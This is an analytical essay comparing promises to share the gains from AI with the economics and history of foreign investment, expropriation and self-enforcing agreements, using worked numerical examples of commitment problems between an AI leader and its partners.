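# Obsolescing bargains and investment treaties: what they show about promises to share the gains from AI

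## Why compare an AI leader with a state that hosts foreign investors?

In AI policy, a sharing promise is a commitment by the state or company that leads in AI to give others part of the later gains, whether as money, access to AI systems, or some control over them. The leader's partners, which may be other states, firms, or investors, usually have to give something first. Suppose a country with a strong chip industry ships $10 billion worth of AI chips to the leading AI state this year. Instead of cash, it accepts a promise that in ten years it will receive a share of the profits from whatever those chips helped to build. By then the leader may have its own chip plants, perhaps designed with help from AI systems trained on those chips. It would no longer need its partner, but it would still owe the payment.

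A company that wants to mine copper abroad can bargain hard before it starts, because the government wants the mine and the company can still go elsewhere. Once the company has sunk the shaft and built the railway, it can't move them, and the government can raise the royalty, rewrite the licence or seize the mine. The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain. Investors and their governments have spent decades building defences against it, and some of those defences have failed in instructive ways. Promises to share the gains from AI have no such record yet, because the large ones have not fallen due.

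### Why meaning it is not enough

Political scientists call this difficulty a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the term for situations in which states cannot reach a bargain they would all prefer because at least one would later have a reason to break it. He was explaining why rational governments fight wars that leave both sides poorer, but the logic also applies to trade and investment.

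Suppose the chips cost the partner $10 billion and add $30 billion to what the leader earns. Any payment between those two figures leaves both sides better off (ignoring interest), and they agree on $15 billion, due in year ten. When year ten comes, the leader compares the $15 billion with what it would lose by not paying, through reduced trade, a damaged reputation and whatever harm the partner and its friends could still do. If that loss is only $4 billion, the leader keeps the money. The partner can foresee this today, so it keeps its chips, and the two sides miss out on a joint gain of $20 billion.

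Let *K* be the partner's cost, *V* the value its contribution adds, *S* the promised payment and *L* the leader's loss from breaking its word. Both sides want the deal if *K* ≤ *S* ≤ *V*, and a purely self-interested leader pays if *S* ≤ *L*. If *V* is at least *K*, some payment meets both conditions only when *L* is also at least *K*. Raising *V* further does not help, so a more lucrative AI project makes the deal no easier unless it also increases the leader's loss from breaking its word. A larger *L* or a smaller *K* does help. With *L* at $4 billion, the partner might still risk $4 billion worth of chips, so a commitment problem can reduce the size of a trade without preventing it.

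Trust can make some deals possible, because some leaders may pay out of honesty, regardless of *L*. If the partner puts the chance that the leader is honest at *q*, and expects nothing from a dishonest leader, it will ship the chips when *q* × *S* is at least *K*. At $30 billion, the highest payment an honest leader could sensibly offer, a one-in-three chance of honesty is enough.

But *q* has to describe the people who will be in charge in ten years, at a moment when they could get away with not paying, and sincerity at signing doesn't guarantee how they will behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) distinguishes two difficulties. The first, which it calls the type shift problem, is that governments change, people in government change their minds, and the prospect of great power may itself alter what they want. The second, the power shift problem, is that behaviour under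 today's constraints is poor evidence about behaviour without them, and a penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a state that AI has made many times richer. The paper is about whether the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a much graver matter than a share of profits, but both difficulties apply to profits too.

An honest leader also can't easily prove that it is honest. Patell and Guest argue that publicly spending money now as a token of good faith works badly when a state expects to become dominant, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from reassuring its rivals and will copy the gesture. The same problem arises in the chip deal. A leader that means to cheat expects to keep the whole $30 billion, while an honest one expects to keep $15 billion, so the cheat can afford to spend more on such a gesture.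 The cheat can also promise a payment of any size, since it will never make the payment. A generous offer is therefore no evidence of good intentions, and might even be a bad sign.

The partner needs a commitment that is stricter than a statement of intent. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an actor commits itself when it makes breaking its word either impossible or significantly harmful to itself, and the commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through.

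This doesn't mean that every promise between states is worthless. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) warned that calling something a "commitment problem" explains little if it means only that states have no government above them. He identified large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power as a mechanism common to several kinds of war. Speed also matters for a promise to share gains. If the leader's advantage grew slowly, it could pay a little each year while it still wanted the partner's chips for the next. If the advantage jumped suddenly, most of the payment would be due after the jump, when the partner would have nothing left to withhold.

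Whether AI will produce such a jump is an open question. Patell and Guest call the idea of a decisive, lasting advantage speculative, and note that doubt about it makes reassurance easier. A partner that thinks the leader may still need it in year ten, or may lose its lead by then, can accept a weaker guarantee than one that expects the leader to dominate permanently.

### Who stands for whom

The host state is the country where an investment is located, and the home state is the investor's country. Expropriation means that a state takes property, either outright or gradually. In the gradual form, called creeping expropriation, taxes and rules eventually leave the owner with legal title but little else. An outside option is what a party can get on its own if the agreement ends. The mining company's outside option is good before it digs and very bad afterwards, while the host state's improves.

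The AI leader corresponds to the host state, and the partner corresponds to the investor. Whatever the partner has already handed over is the sunk investment, spending that it cannot recover or move. The comparison becomes literal when foreigners buy shares in an AI company, because the government of the country where that company is based could take those shares, force a sale or tax the profits away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, under which people and governments around the world could own parts of the companies that build advanced AI, depends on this kind of foreign ownership.

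| In foreign investment | A sharing promise (by analogy) | Shares in an AI company (literally) |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | The AI leader | The government of the company's country |
| Investor | The partner | The foreign shareholder |
| Sunk investment | Chips, capital, data or restraint already given | The money paid for the shares |
| Expropriation | The leader withholds or whittles down the promised share | The government takes the shares or drains their value |
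| Home state | The partner's own government, if the partner is a firm | The shareholder's own government |

The two columns on the right are worth keeping separate because a different party breaks the deal in each. Under a sharing promise, the party that made the promise might go back on it. A shareholder can lose everything because the managers' government stepped in, even though the managers would gladly have paid the dividend.

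The bottom row also leaves out a difference. A mining firm in trouble can ask its home state for help, but a partner that is itself a state has no home state to turn to.

If the AI leader is a company, the courts and government of its own country are normally strong enough to hold it to its promises, and a partner with a binding contract can sue there. But this protects the partner only while the government is willing to enforce the contract against one of its own leading companies. Patell and Guest give reasons to doubt that company and state will stay clearly separate, since governments may buy strategic capabilities from AI companies or tie themselves more closely to them. If that happens, a partner that signed a contract with a company may in effect be dealing with a state.

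### What changes hands

Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and six co-authors wrote *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper groups what an AI leader might offer in a bargain by stage of production. The first group is inputs, which are computing power, trained engineers, data and knowledge of training methods. The second is access to finished systems through an application, an interface that lets other software call the model, or downloadable model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The third is money, in the form of cash transfers, company shares or payments from an international fund.

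A partner worried about default would instead sort the same list by how easily the leader can take each thing back. Cash already paid is fairly safe, and weights that a partner has downloaded stay on its own machines. The leader can end interface access, or access to computers in its data centres, at any time. Dennis and colleagues list a provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access as needed among the attractions of cloud computing, but that ability is the main hazard for a partner that has already supplied its chips.

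Their categories do not include control, which would give a partner a vote on how the leader uses its systems, or a veto over some uses. A partner with a working veto could block the breach of every other promise, so control looks like the strongest offer. But unless something beyond the leader's reach makes the veto effective, it depends on the leader continuing to honour it, and the leader has the same temptation to break it as any other promise.

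Dennis and colleagues find three motives in calls to share the gains from AI. The first is to speed up growth in poorer countries and cushion workers who lose their jobs to AI. The second is to help poorer countries build and regulate technology themselves, without depending on foreign suppliers. The third is geopolitical. A leading state may share because it wants other countries to adopt safety standards, support its diplomacy or help enforce export controls. The United States has had to bring in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict sales of chip technology to China, because the supply chain runs through all of them.

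The geopolitical motive produces the bargain that resembles foreign investment, since the partner gives something up in return for benefits it hopes to get. The comparison works well when the partner provides chips, data or capital, but less well when it offers restraint. Dennis and colleagues describe a deal in which leading states share windfalls and useful technologies so that others do not pursue risky AI programmes of their own; if the commitment is credible, a country may gain more by cutting its AI spending than by racing. A country that holds back hands nothing over to the leader and can restart its programme at any time, but it cannot recover the lost years. If the leader has pulled far ahead in the meantime, the option of racing may be worth very little, and that loss is the equivalent of an investor's sunk investment.

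A country can be left exposed even if it receives the benefits of AI for free. Dennis and colleagues note that leading states could go back on their commitments, and that countries which had planned around the benefits might end up more vulnerable than before. For example, a health service that has rebuilt its clinics around a foreign AI system has made an investment it can't recover, even if it paid the leader nothing.

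The record of international promises to share gives partners some reason for caution. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, exceeded it in 2023. Recipients gave nothing in exchange for that aid, so the shortfall is weak evidence about a bargain. Genetic resources are a closer comparison. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe that poorer countries which give access to such resources usually fail to receive the benefits of the resulting research, including pandemic products, despite several international agreements. The chip deal has the same structure, because partners contribute first and their return then depends on someone who already has what they wanted. The observation about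 genetic resources is a general judgement without figures, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how often promises fail.

Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI sharing to go the same way, becoming an instrument of rivalry between the United States and China that deepens dependence. They suggest finding countries with bargaining power, and name India because of the size of its market. That leverage lasts, since India could close its market in year ten as well as in year one, whereas a shipment of chips is gone once delivered. Timing matters even for countries without such leverage. Writing about bargains between people and AI systems, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that the terms of any commitment device reflect each side's bargaining power when they are set, so the weaker side does best to settle them while it still has some.

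The investment comparison is most useful for promises about money and access. It may not help when a government fears for its existence, because an investor stands to lose only a mine or a shareholding. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) claims that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when each believes its survival is at stake. If so, a share of profits will not reassure such a government.

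The comparison needs care, because an investor in a small country can often hope that someone is more powerful than the host, such as the investor's home state or a foreign court that can reach the host's bank accounts. The partner of a dominant AI leader may have no one like that. So we need to ask which devices can make a party keep its promise when no enforcer is stronger than that party, not just whether investors have found protection somewhere.

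## How does a bargain decay once the money is spent?

Vernon set out the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which grew out of a Harvard project on large American multinationals. Eden (2000) reviews his work in *The realist adjusts the sails* and explains that Vernon saw companies and states as legitimate institutions whose aims were bound to collide. A company answers to its shareholders and works across borders, while a government answers to its citizens and has wider aims than profit. On this view, an ordinary government may break a contract by doing what its citizens expect.

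The economist Charles Kindleberger had suggested two years earlier that a host's bargaining strength might tend to grow. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) recounts his model, in which a company and a government each have something the other needs. The lowest return the company will accept just covers the cost of its capital. The highest return the government will allow is the point at which it would rather leave the copper in the ground. The two sides' bargaining strength determines where the return falls between these limits, and Vernon explained why it shifts.

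### From good terms to reopened terms

Eden, Lenway and Schuler retell Vernon's account in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. At the start, the company is strong because it has money and skills that the host country lacks and is free to go elsewhere. The longer it stays after building, the worse the deal tends to look to the government, particularly if the project earns far more than either side expected and the profits go to a parent company abroad. Meanwhile, local firms learn the trade until one of them could perhaps take over, and the government then asks for more.

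Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2024), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, analyse deals between multinationals and host states with a rule from the mathematician John Nash. When the two sides have equal bargaining power, each gets its outside option (what it would get without a deal) plus half of what cooperation adds. If a project yields *V*, and the outside options of company and host are *C* and *H*, the company gets *C* + ½(*V* − *C* − *H*).

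A hypothetical mine costs $1 billion to build and yields $2 billion after running costs. Without a deal before construction, the company keeps its $1 billion and the host country gets nothing. If the deal collapses after construction, the company could salvage perhaps $0.2 billion in equipment, while the host's earnings would depend on how well it could run the mine alone.

| Stage (figures in $ billion) | Company's outside option | Host's outside option | Company gets | Host gets |
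|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Mine built, host cannot run it | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Host can run it badly | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Host can run it nearly as well | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Once the company has spent the money, its expected take falls by $0.4 billion, but it still comes out slightly ahead. It starts to lose money when the host learns to manage without it. A company that foresees this won't build unless something besides the contract holds the host to the original terms.

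### Four causes, and which of them an AI leader would share

Vernon's story runs together several causes that can operate separately: sunk assets, the disappearance of risk, learning by the host, and domestic politics.

Sunk assets are the most familiar cause of decay. Bhaumik and colleagues give the example of the Dabhol power station in India, where the American company Enron faced an attempt to renegotiate its contract. A power station can't be moved to a friendlier country. The same cause would apply fully to an AI leader's promises wherever the partner pays up front. But chips go out of date, so a leader that still needs the next generation has a reason to keep paying for the last one.

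The disappearance of risk weakens the bargain in a different way, and would do so even if the company could pack up and leave. Suppose an oil company drills one well in each of ten countries, at $100 million a well. One well yields $1.5 billion and the other nine are dry, so the company makes 50% on its money overall. The government with the successful well sees a foreigner who put in $100 million and is taking out fifteen times as much. Letting the company keep five times its outlay on that well sounds generous, but would leave it with a $500 million loss across all ten. *Patterns and Trends in Agreements with Foreign Countries*, a chapter on oil and mineral contracts, similarly observes that concession terms both sides thought a reasonable match of risk and return look very different to many people five or ten years later, after the find.

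Of the causes of decay, this one would apply most fully to an AI leader. A partner country that ships chips before anybody knows whether the project will succeed takes the kind of risk an oil company takes when it drills a well. The better the AI turns out, the more absurd the partner's promised share will look to the people who have to pay it. Careful drafting can help to some extent. The contract could give the partner a smaller percentage at very high profits, so that a later government has less to resent. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* (Sauvant and Wells, 2021) similarly advises governments to protect themselves by settling in the first contract what happens if prices soar or a deposit proves surprisingly rich.

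The way a host country learns from a foreign investor applies only partly to AI. The mining country starts out not knowing how to mine and learns the business from the investor. The AI leader already knows how to run its AI systems, but it might learn to make what its partner supplies, such as advanced chips, and AI could speed up that learning. If the partner supplies cash, the leader has nothing to learn and can do without the partner as soon as the cash arrives, unless it needs more.

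Domestic politics is the hardest of the four to predict. Bhaumik and colleagues describe a government as weighing the welfare of its population against the private benefits of its ruling elite, with democracies giving more weight to the population. Neither group includes the foreign investor, who has no vote and usually isn't part of the elite, though an investor can buy or earn support from both. A partner country's citizens would be in the same position with the AI leader's government, whether it is a democracy or an autocracy.

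Some scholars of expropriation think politics explains most of it. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, compared the case histories of 28 governments that took foreign property in every major sector of the economy. In 19 of them, radical leaders had taken power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence, in countries where resentment of dependence on foreigners was strong. Another seven governments had similar grievances but took office peacefully. Leaders who had overthrown a regime they considered illegitimate felt no duty to honour the contracts it had signed. This is the most violent form of the "type shift" that Patell and Guest worry about in an AI leader.

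The colonial grievances behind many of these takings have no obvious counterpart in a sharing promise. But Kennedy also asked why Salvador Allende's government in Chile expropriated on a massive scale when elected leaders with similar socialist aims in Argentina, Brazil and Bolivia did not. He concluded that Chile differed because foreigners owned its copper, a strategic industry on which the whole economy depended. In the other three countries, foreigners had never dominated the vital natural resources or had already lost them. If Bostrom's proposal for worldwide ownership of AI companies worked as intended, the leading country would be in Chile's position, because foreigners would own a good part of what might be its most strategic industry.

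### How often governments took foreign property

In the standard count, reported by Thomas and Worrall, the management professor Stephen Kobrin found that governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up their property between 1960 and 1976. He included direct expropriation, forced sales, renegotiations that transferred ownership, and seizures outside the law. By book value, these firms made up 4.4% of the foreign-owned stock in those countries, or 3.3% excluding agriculture. Thomas and Worrall also cite a much higher estimate for 1956–1972, that governments took nearly 20% of all assets without compensation, but Cuba accounts for most of that share.

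A loss of 4.4% over seventeen years is about a quarter of one per cent a year, which a large company could treat as a cost of doing business if every investor faced the same risk. Kennedy's figures show that the risk was uneven. He counted 598 "acts" of expropriation in 79 developing countries from 1960 to 1985. One act covers all the firms that a country takes in a single industry in a single year, so that 233 Sri Lankan tea estates do not outweigh one giant copper company. More than 300 governments held power in those countries over the period, but the 28 he classed as mass expropriators committed 374 of the acts. Most investors therefore lost nothing, and a few lost nearly everything when such a government took power. A low average is little comfort to a partner that has made one very large bargain with one leader.

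Kennedy's emphasis on ideology and Vernon's on bargaining power may conflict less than they seem to. Thomas and Worrall quote Kobrin's judgement that only a small minority of the countries that took foreign firms' property did so en masse for ideological reasons. Elsewhere, governments used forced sales selectively, as one of several ways to gain more control over foreign firms. Revolutions could therefore account for much of the total takings while Vernon's mechanism operated in more countries. Politics and bargaining power can also combine, since a new government can act on its resentment more easily once the mine is built.

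Expropriations became much rarer after the late 1970s. Thomas and Worrall, writing in 1990, reported no major ones after 1978, and Kennedy's count also falls steeply in the first half of the 1980s. Kennedy lists four reasons Kobrin gave for the decline. Governments had already taken nearly all of the most sensitive mines and oil fields by 1976. Memories of colonial rule were fading. Officials had become skilled enough to regulate foreign companies instead of seizing them. Countries also needed foreign capital more after the oil shocks, as their debts grew.

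Only the last of these suggests that bargains had become safer for a partner, because the host still wanted something from abroad. Kennedy doubted even that. He thought greater dependence on foreign money breeds the resentment that leads to expropriation, so a debt crisis might postpone takings and make them worse. He also thought Iran cast doubt on the idea that skilled regulators don't need to expropriate. Iran had controlled foreign companies about as effectively as any developing country, yet its revolutionaries took foreign property on a massive scale in 1979 and 1980 because they wanted to be rid of the Shah's allies.

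In the 1990s governments were far more welcoming to investors. *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced* (Wint, 2005) cites a United Nations finding that 95% of changes to investment policies between 1991 and 2002 made conditions easier for investors. In his last book, *In the Hurricane's Eye* (1998), Vernon warned that this calm was coming to an end, and that host governments would go on asking established investors "What have you done for me lately?" Takings did become more frequent again from the mid-1990s, though they stayed below the level of the 1970s. Mines and oil fields were the most vulnerable, and the timing of takings followed the price of what they produced. This link fits Vernon's account, because a price boom makes an old contract look too generous to the investor even when the regime hasn't changed.

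### Taking less than everything

A government can take more from an investor without seizing its assets, so counts of seizures leave out a good deal. Britain is not known for expropriation, yet it raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982, as Thomas and Worrall note. The companies kept their platforms and licences. Such a tax increase may be a legitimate decision about a country's own oil, but if it goes far enough it may also be creeping expropriation. Tax increases appeal to governments largely because no clear line separates the two.

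How governments expropriate seems to depend on how tightly domestic institutions restrain those in power. Earlier research had concluded that democratic institutions make expropriation less likely. In *Covert Confiscation*, a study of takings in developing countries between 1960 and 2014, Esberg and Perlman found that governments under such constraints also choose different methods, avoiding the most open forms of seizure. In a 2021 draft, they name forced sale and contract renegotiation as examples of covert methods.

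Restrictions on moving money have a similar effect. The political science site Good Authority contrasts Venezuela's seizures from ExxonMobil in 2007 and General Motors in 2017 with a subtler danger called transfer risk. An American company may earn pesos in Argentina that the government won't let it change into dollars, or lets it change only at an artificially poor rate. The company still owns its factory and its profits, but its shareholders can't get the profits. *Even constrained governments steal*, a paper by Noel Johnston and co-authors, describes this practice as more widespread than outright seizure and says that governments with strong checks on executive power also do it.

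These findings matter for AI because the states most likely to lead are rich and have functioning bureaucracies, and some have independent courts. A partner of such a state should worry less about a decree cancelling its share than about a new tax on AI profits paid abroad, a security rule that narrows its access to the best models, or a requirement that it spend its dividend inside the leader's borders. The leader could have a respectable justification for each, so the partner would have trouble proving that the leader had broken its promise, and other states would have trouble deciding whether to punish the leader.

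Sauvant and Wells are more optimistic about the investor's position. They think investment treaties now protect companies from unwanted renegotiation, so governments can no longer easily rewrite a contract after a price boom. If they are right, the old pattern stopped because outsiders enforced the bargain, even though host governments were still tempted to rewrite it. The improvement would then be of little use to a partner with no outsider to enforce its bargain.

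### Why many factories kept their terms

Vernon built his theory on raw materials. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, tested whether it also held for factories, using data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He measured the outcome of each bargain by the share of the subsidiary that the American parent owned. His results supported the general idea that bargaining power shapes the outcome, but he did not find the built-in decay over time that scholars had found in mining and oil. Power might shift to the host where technology was mature and the subsidiary had few links to a global production network. But the bargain decayed very slowly, and the company's power might even grow, where technology kept changing and production was becoming integrated across borders.

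A government can seize a factory, but the designs for its future products are in a laboratory abroad. If the factory makes gearboxes for cars that the parent company assembles and sells elsewhere, the seized plant has no customer. Eden and colleagues add that factories tend to be smaller and easier to move than mines, and that local firms find a manufacturer's know-how harder to copy.

In Mexico's car industry, the bargain moved in the investors' favour. Bennett and Sharpe, in a 1979 study that Eden and colleagues summarise, found that the Mexican government was strongest when the foreign carmakers were trying to get in, because it controlled access to a market they wanted. Once inside, the companies built networks of local suppliers and dealers who depended on them and, according to Thomas and Worrall, lobbied for them. Domestic politics therefore helped the foreign companies, although it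 is expected to turn against them.

Ownership is a rough measure of bargaining success, as Kobrin recognised. Suppose the parent holds 60%. If it wanted 100% and the government wanted it to have 50%, it has won a fifth of the disputed stake. If it wanted 66% and the government wanted it to have 40%, it has won about three-quarters. A government could also leave ownership unchanged and take its gains through taxes or price controls, which ownership figures would not show. Kobrin dropped eleven companies from his survey because they no longer manufactured in developing countries. Host governments may not have driven them out, but if some did, the survey is missing the bargains that decayed most.

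*Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory* (Vachani 1995) tracked American, British and other European manufacturers in India and came to a different result. Over the fifteen years after India passed restrictive legislation, the foreign parents' ownership declined, as Vernon's theory predicts. American companies kept a smaller share of their original holdings than European companies did.

The two studies asked different questions. Vachani distinguishes static bargaining success, which is how much of a subsidiary the company owns at a given moment, from dynamic success, which is how much of its original share it keeps. He found that some factors that earlier research had linked to a high ownership share matter less for keeping that share, or have a different effect. A company can therefore negotiate a large share and still be losing it. A survey that compares subsidiaries across many countries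 is useful for explaining who has the larger share, but it is not well suited to showing how a particular share shrinks.

Vachani's and Kobrin's findings also conflict less on causes than on the overall result. According to Eden and colleagues, Vachani found that companies with more advanced technology or larger investments kept their terms better over the long run. The finding on technology agrees with Kobrin's. India's economy was also heavily protected in those years, so many subsidiaries probably had few links to production elsewhere, which is one of the conditions under which Kobrin expected power to shift. The foreign companies also received benefits from the Indian government in exchange for reducing their stakes, and Vachani measured the effect of those benefits.

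Some cases from the oil industry suggest that investors in any industry are protected by having something the host still wants and can't take, and that the division between mines and factories was always a stand-in for this. Kobrin points out that drilling in deep water required new technology, which gave the oil companies back some of their lost bargaining power, and that Vernon had allowed for such reversals from the start. Foreign oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program by cancelling new investment, enlisting the American government and moving out rigs, which, unlike wells, can leave the country.

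Thomas and Worrall dispute that manufacturing is an exception. In their formal model, the host's returns tend to rise there too, even when neither technology nor the host's skills change, and only an especially strong opposing force can overcome this tendency. The case studies are compatible with that view, because Mexican suppliers and a steady flow of new car designs may have been strong enough to counter the rise.

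### A bargain that never closes

By the early 2000s many scholars of international business had concluded that Vernon's model was no longer useful. Few governments negotiated entry any more, and the bargains they did make seldom seemed to decay. Eden and colleagues proposed to save the model by dropping two of its assumptions: that the important bargain happens when the company enters, and that the host gains bargaining power over time. In their political bargaining model, companies and governments negotiate repeatedly, usually industry by industry, over taxes, regulation, trade rules and whatever else affects profits. The outcome depends on what each side wants, what it has to offer and what constrains it, and the decay Vernon described is one possible result.

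In this model, the goals of governments and companies need not conflict. A government that wants a competitive electronics industry and a company that wants a good place to make electronics can both gain for decades. A foreign company starts without the legitimacy of a local firm, but if it finds local partners and behaves well, it may come to count as an insider and lose bargaining power more slowly. Voters, unions and treaties with other countries also constrain governments.

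The model describes the Mexican carmakers and the Chilean copper companies equally well, but its weakness is that almost any history fits it. Power can move in either direction, depending on goals, resources and constraints, so the analyst has to work out which way it will move from the details of each case. Bhaumik and colleagues also complain that research on these bargains has studied differences between companies closely while treating the state as an abstraction. They would ask what a particular government wants and what it could get elsewhere, including from domestic firms that offer political benefits foreign companies can't match.

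When judging a sharing promise, it is most useful to know who holds the technology that keeps changing. In the factories Kobrin studied, the foreign investor held it, and the host country had to stay on good terms with the investor to get the next version. In most sharing promises the AI leader holds it, so the changing technology that protected manufacturers instead strengthens the party that might break its promise. A partner that gave money or data once is in the same position as the mine owner. So is a foreign shareholder, because a government that takes foreigners' shares in a domestic AI company keeps the engineers and laboratories.

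The suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines most resemble Kobrin's manufacturers. They keep improving their products, so the leader needs the next shipment as much as it needed the last. Their production is also spread over several countries, so the leader could not gain control of it by seizing one plant. They could expect the leader to keep its promise as long as both conditions last, but a leader that understood this would have good reason to spend some of its new wealth on building a chip industry at home.

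## When can a promise hold with no court behind it?

A chip supplier can punish a leader that breaks its promise by withholding the next shipment. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when it rests on threats like this, with no court or stronger state behind it. Under such an agreement, as Halac (2012) defines it, both sides would rather honour the terms and carry on than break them and end the relationship. The value of the relationship therefore limits what either side can credibly promise to pay. If the leader broke the chip deal, it would lose whatever it still hoped to gain from the supplier.

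Thomas and Worrall modelled an agreement of this kind between a foreign company and a host state. They circulated the model in 1990 and published it in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1994.

### One year at a time

In each year of the model, the company first decides how much to invest. Chance then determines how good the year is, for instance through the price of what the investment produces. Finally, the host sees the output and decides how much of it to keep. It can keep everything, because it is sovereign and no court can stop it.

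In the basic version of the model, the investment wears out within the year, so the company decides each year whether to invest again. It can enforce the deal only by refusing. If the host ever takes more than its agreed share, the company never invests again, and the host, which can't run the project itself, earns nothing from then on. Thomas and Worrall assume the company gets no help from its home government or from other companies, because they saw good evidence that firms could not generally expect any. The model therefore suits a partner with nobody stronger to call on.

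Let *t* be what the agreement gives the host this year, *V* the value next year of everything it will give the host from then on, and *r* this year's whole output. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, converts next year's money into this year's. At 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. The host keeps the agreement if

*t* + *dV* ≥ *r*.

For the promise to hold, keeping the deal must be worth at least as much to the government as seizing everything once. The company can also walk away, so at every date it must expect to at least break even from then on.

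The agreement fails if both sides know when their dealings will end. In the last year of a ten-year arrangement, the host has no future gains to protect, so it would seize whatever it found. The company foresees this and doesn't invest in year ten. But then the host has no reason to hold back in year nine, so the company won't invest that year either. The same reasoning carries back to year one, and nobody invests. *Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp, 2008) presents a later, similar model in which the same thing happens for any fixed number of rounds, so a hundred-year contract would do no better.

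An unknown end date weakens a promise less than a known one does. If there is an 80% chance each year that the dealings will continue, a host with a discount factor of 0.95 acts as if its discount factor were 0.76. A government that may soon lose office is in a similar position. Azzimonti (2018), in *The Politics of FDI Expropriation*, finds that more political turnover strengthens the incentive to expropriate, partly because the current government may receive none of the later payments.

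The chip deal is less secure than a ten-year arrangement because the partner delivers all the chips in the first year. Spreading the deliveries over ten years would help only if the leader still wanted the last one. If both sides expected AI to make the leader self-sufficient by a known date, the partner would expect the leader to stop sharing the gains then, and so would have no reason to make the last delivery before it. The same reasoning would then apply to each earlier delivery, so the agreement would fail even if the contract had no end date.

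### How much investment a threat can protect

A simplified numerical example, which is not Thomas and Worrall's own, illustrates this. Suppose an investment of *I* yields 2√*I* every year with certainty. The most profitable investment is 1, which yields 2 and leaves a profit of 1. Beyond that, an extra unit costs more than it brings in.

To make the agreement as attractive to the host as possible, let it have the whole profit every year, while the company just gets its money back. A sum paid every year for ever, starting now, is worth that sum divided by 1 − *d*. The host therefore compares (2√*I* − *I*)/(1 − *d*) with the 2√*I* it could seize today. Rearranging gives

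*d* × 2√*I* ≥ *I*, which means *I* ≤ 4*d*².

The discounted output has to cover the investment. When *d* is 0.5, the limit on investment is exactly 1, which just allows the best level. When *d* is 0.3, the limit falls to 0.36. The company won't invest more than that whatever the host promises, and the yearly profit is 0.84 instead of 1.

In this example, some investment takes place even when the host is very impatient, because the first small amounts are extremely productive. But Thomas and Worrall show that if there is a ceiling on how much a dollar of investment can yield, no deal is possible below some minimum discount factor.

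The agreement is harder to keep when output varies by chance. In one of Thomas and Worrall's examples, average output is the same, but half the years yield nothing and half yield 4√*I*. Sustaining the best investment then requires a discount factor of at least two-thirds, up from one-half. In a good year the host can seize twice the average output, but it would still lose only average future gains. A leader whose AI turned out far better than expected might likewise have an exceptional gain to keep and only ordinary future dealings to lose.

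### Starting small and paying late

Thomas and Worrall found that the company does better by starting with a small investment, increasing it over time, and paying the host nothing until the build-up is almost complete, even though nothing in their model except luck changes from year to year. A payment due in year five gives the host a reason to keep the agreement in years one to four, and that reason ends once the company has paid. As the payment comes closer, the host has more to lose by breaking the agreement, so the company can safely invest more.

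With *d* at 0.9, the company's best plan in the worked example is as follows.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Payment to the host | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

This plan is worth about 8.5 to the company at the start, while the best agreement that never changes is worth 8.1. The best plan is still inefficient, because investment is too low for the first five years.

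When luck varies from year to year, investment can rise but does not fall. A very good year tempts the host to break the deal, so the company has to promise it more for the future, and the larger promise makes a larger investment safe. A bad year leaves both the promise and the investment unchanged. Investment keeps rising until it reaches the best level, or the highest level the host is patient enough to sustain. Thomas and Worrall get much the same pattern when equipment lasts for many years. They also get it when the host dislikes risk, provided the dislike is not too strong, though the host may then receive something in the early years.

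The company's expected future return falls as all this happens. This is Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but neither side has broken a promise, because both agreed to the shift at the start. A rise in the host country's share is therefore not proof of bad faith.

Some real contracts look like this. Many governments offer new investors a tax holiday, a period of little or no tax, and collect later. In the 1970s the Andean Pact countries required new foreign firms to sell 51% of their ownership over 15 to 20 years. The oil company Imperial cancelled its tar sands project at Cold Lake in Canada in 1981, then resumed it in six stages. One executive explained that the company wanted to be sure "the incentives are still there". These cases fit the model but don't prove it. Thomas and Worrall mention a rival explanation for tax holidays, that productive countries use them to signal their productivity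 to companies.

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, showed that the pattern extends well beyond foreign investment. In his model, one party, such as an employer or a lender, is bound by the current agreement, while the other could shirk or default. If the temptation to break the agreement is strong enough to matter, every efficient agreement settles, after a finite time, on the terms that are best for the party who could break it. The bound party's initial bargaining power affects only the early phase, when that party takes a large share of the gains.

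In Ray's model, a partner that is in a strong position when it signs can secure good early years, but that strength doesn't affect the terms the deal eventually settles into, so the partner should take its gains early. This qualifies the advice in *Human-AI Mutualism* that the weaker side should settle terms while it still has bargaining power.

Under the usual sharing promise, the partner waits for its gains. An agreement based on Thomas and Worrall's model would reverse this order. The partner would ship a few chips at a time and take its share of the gains as they arrived, and the leader would receive its largest benefit last.

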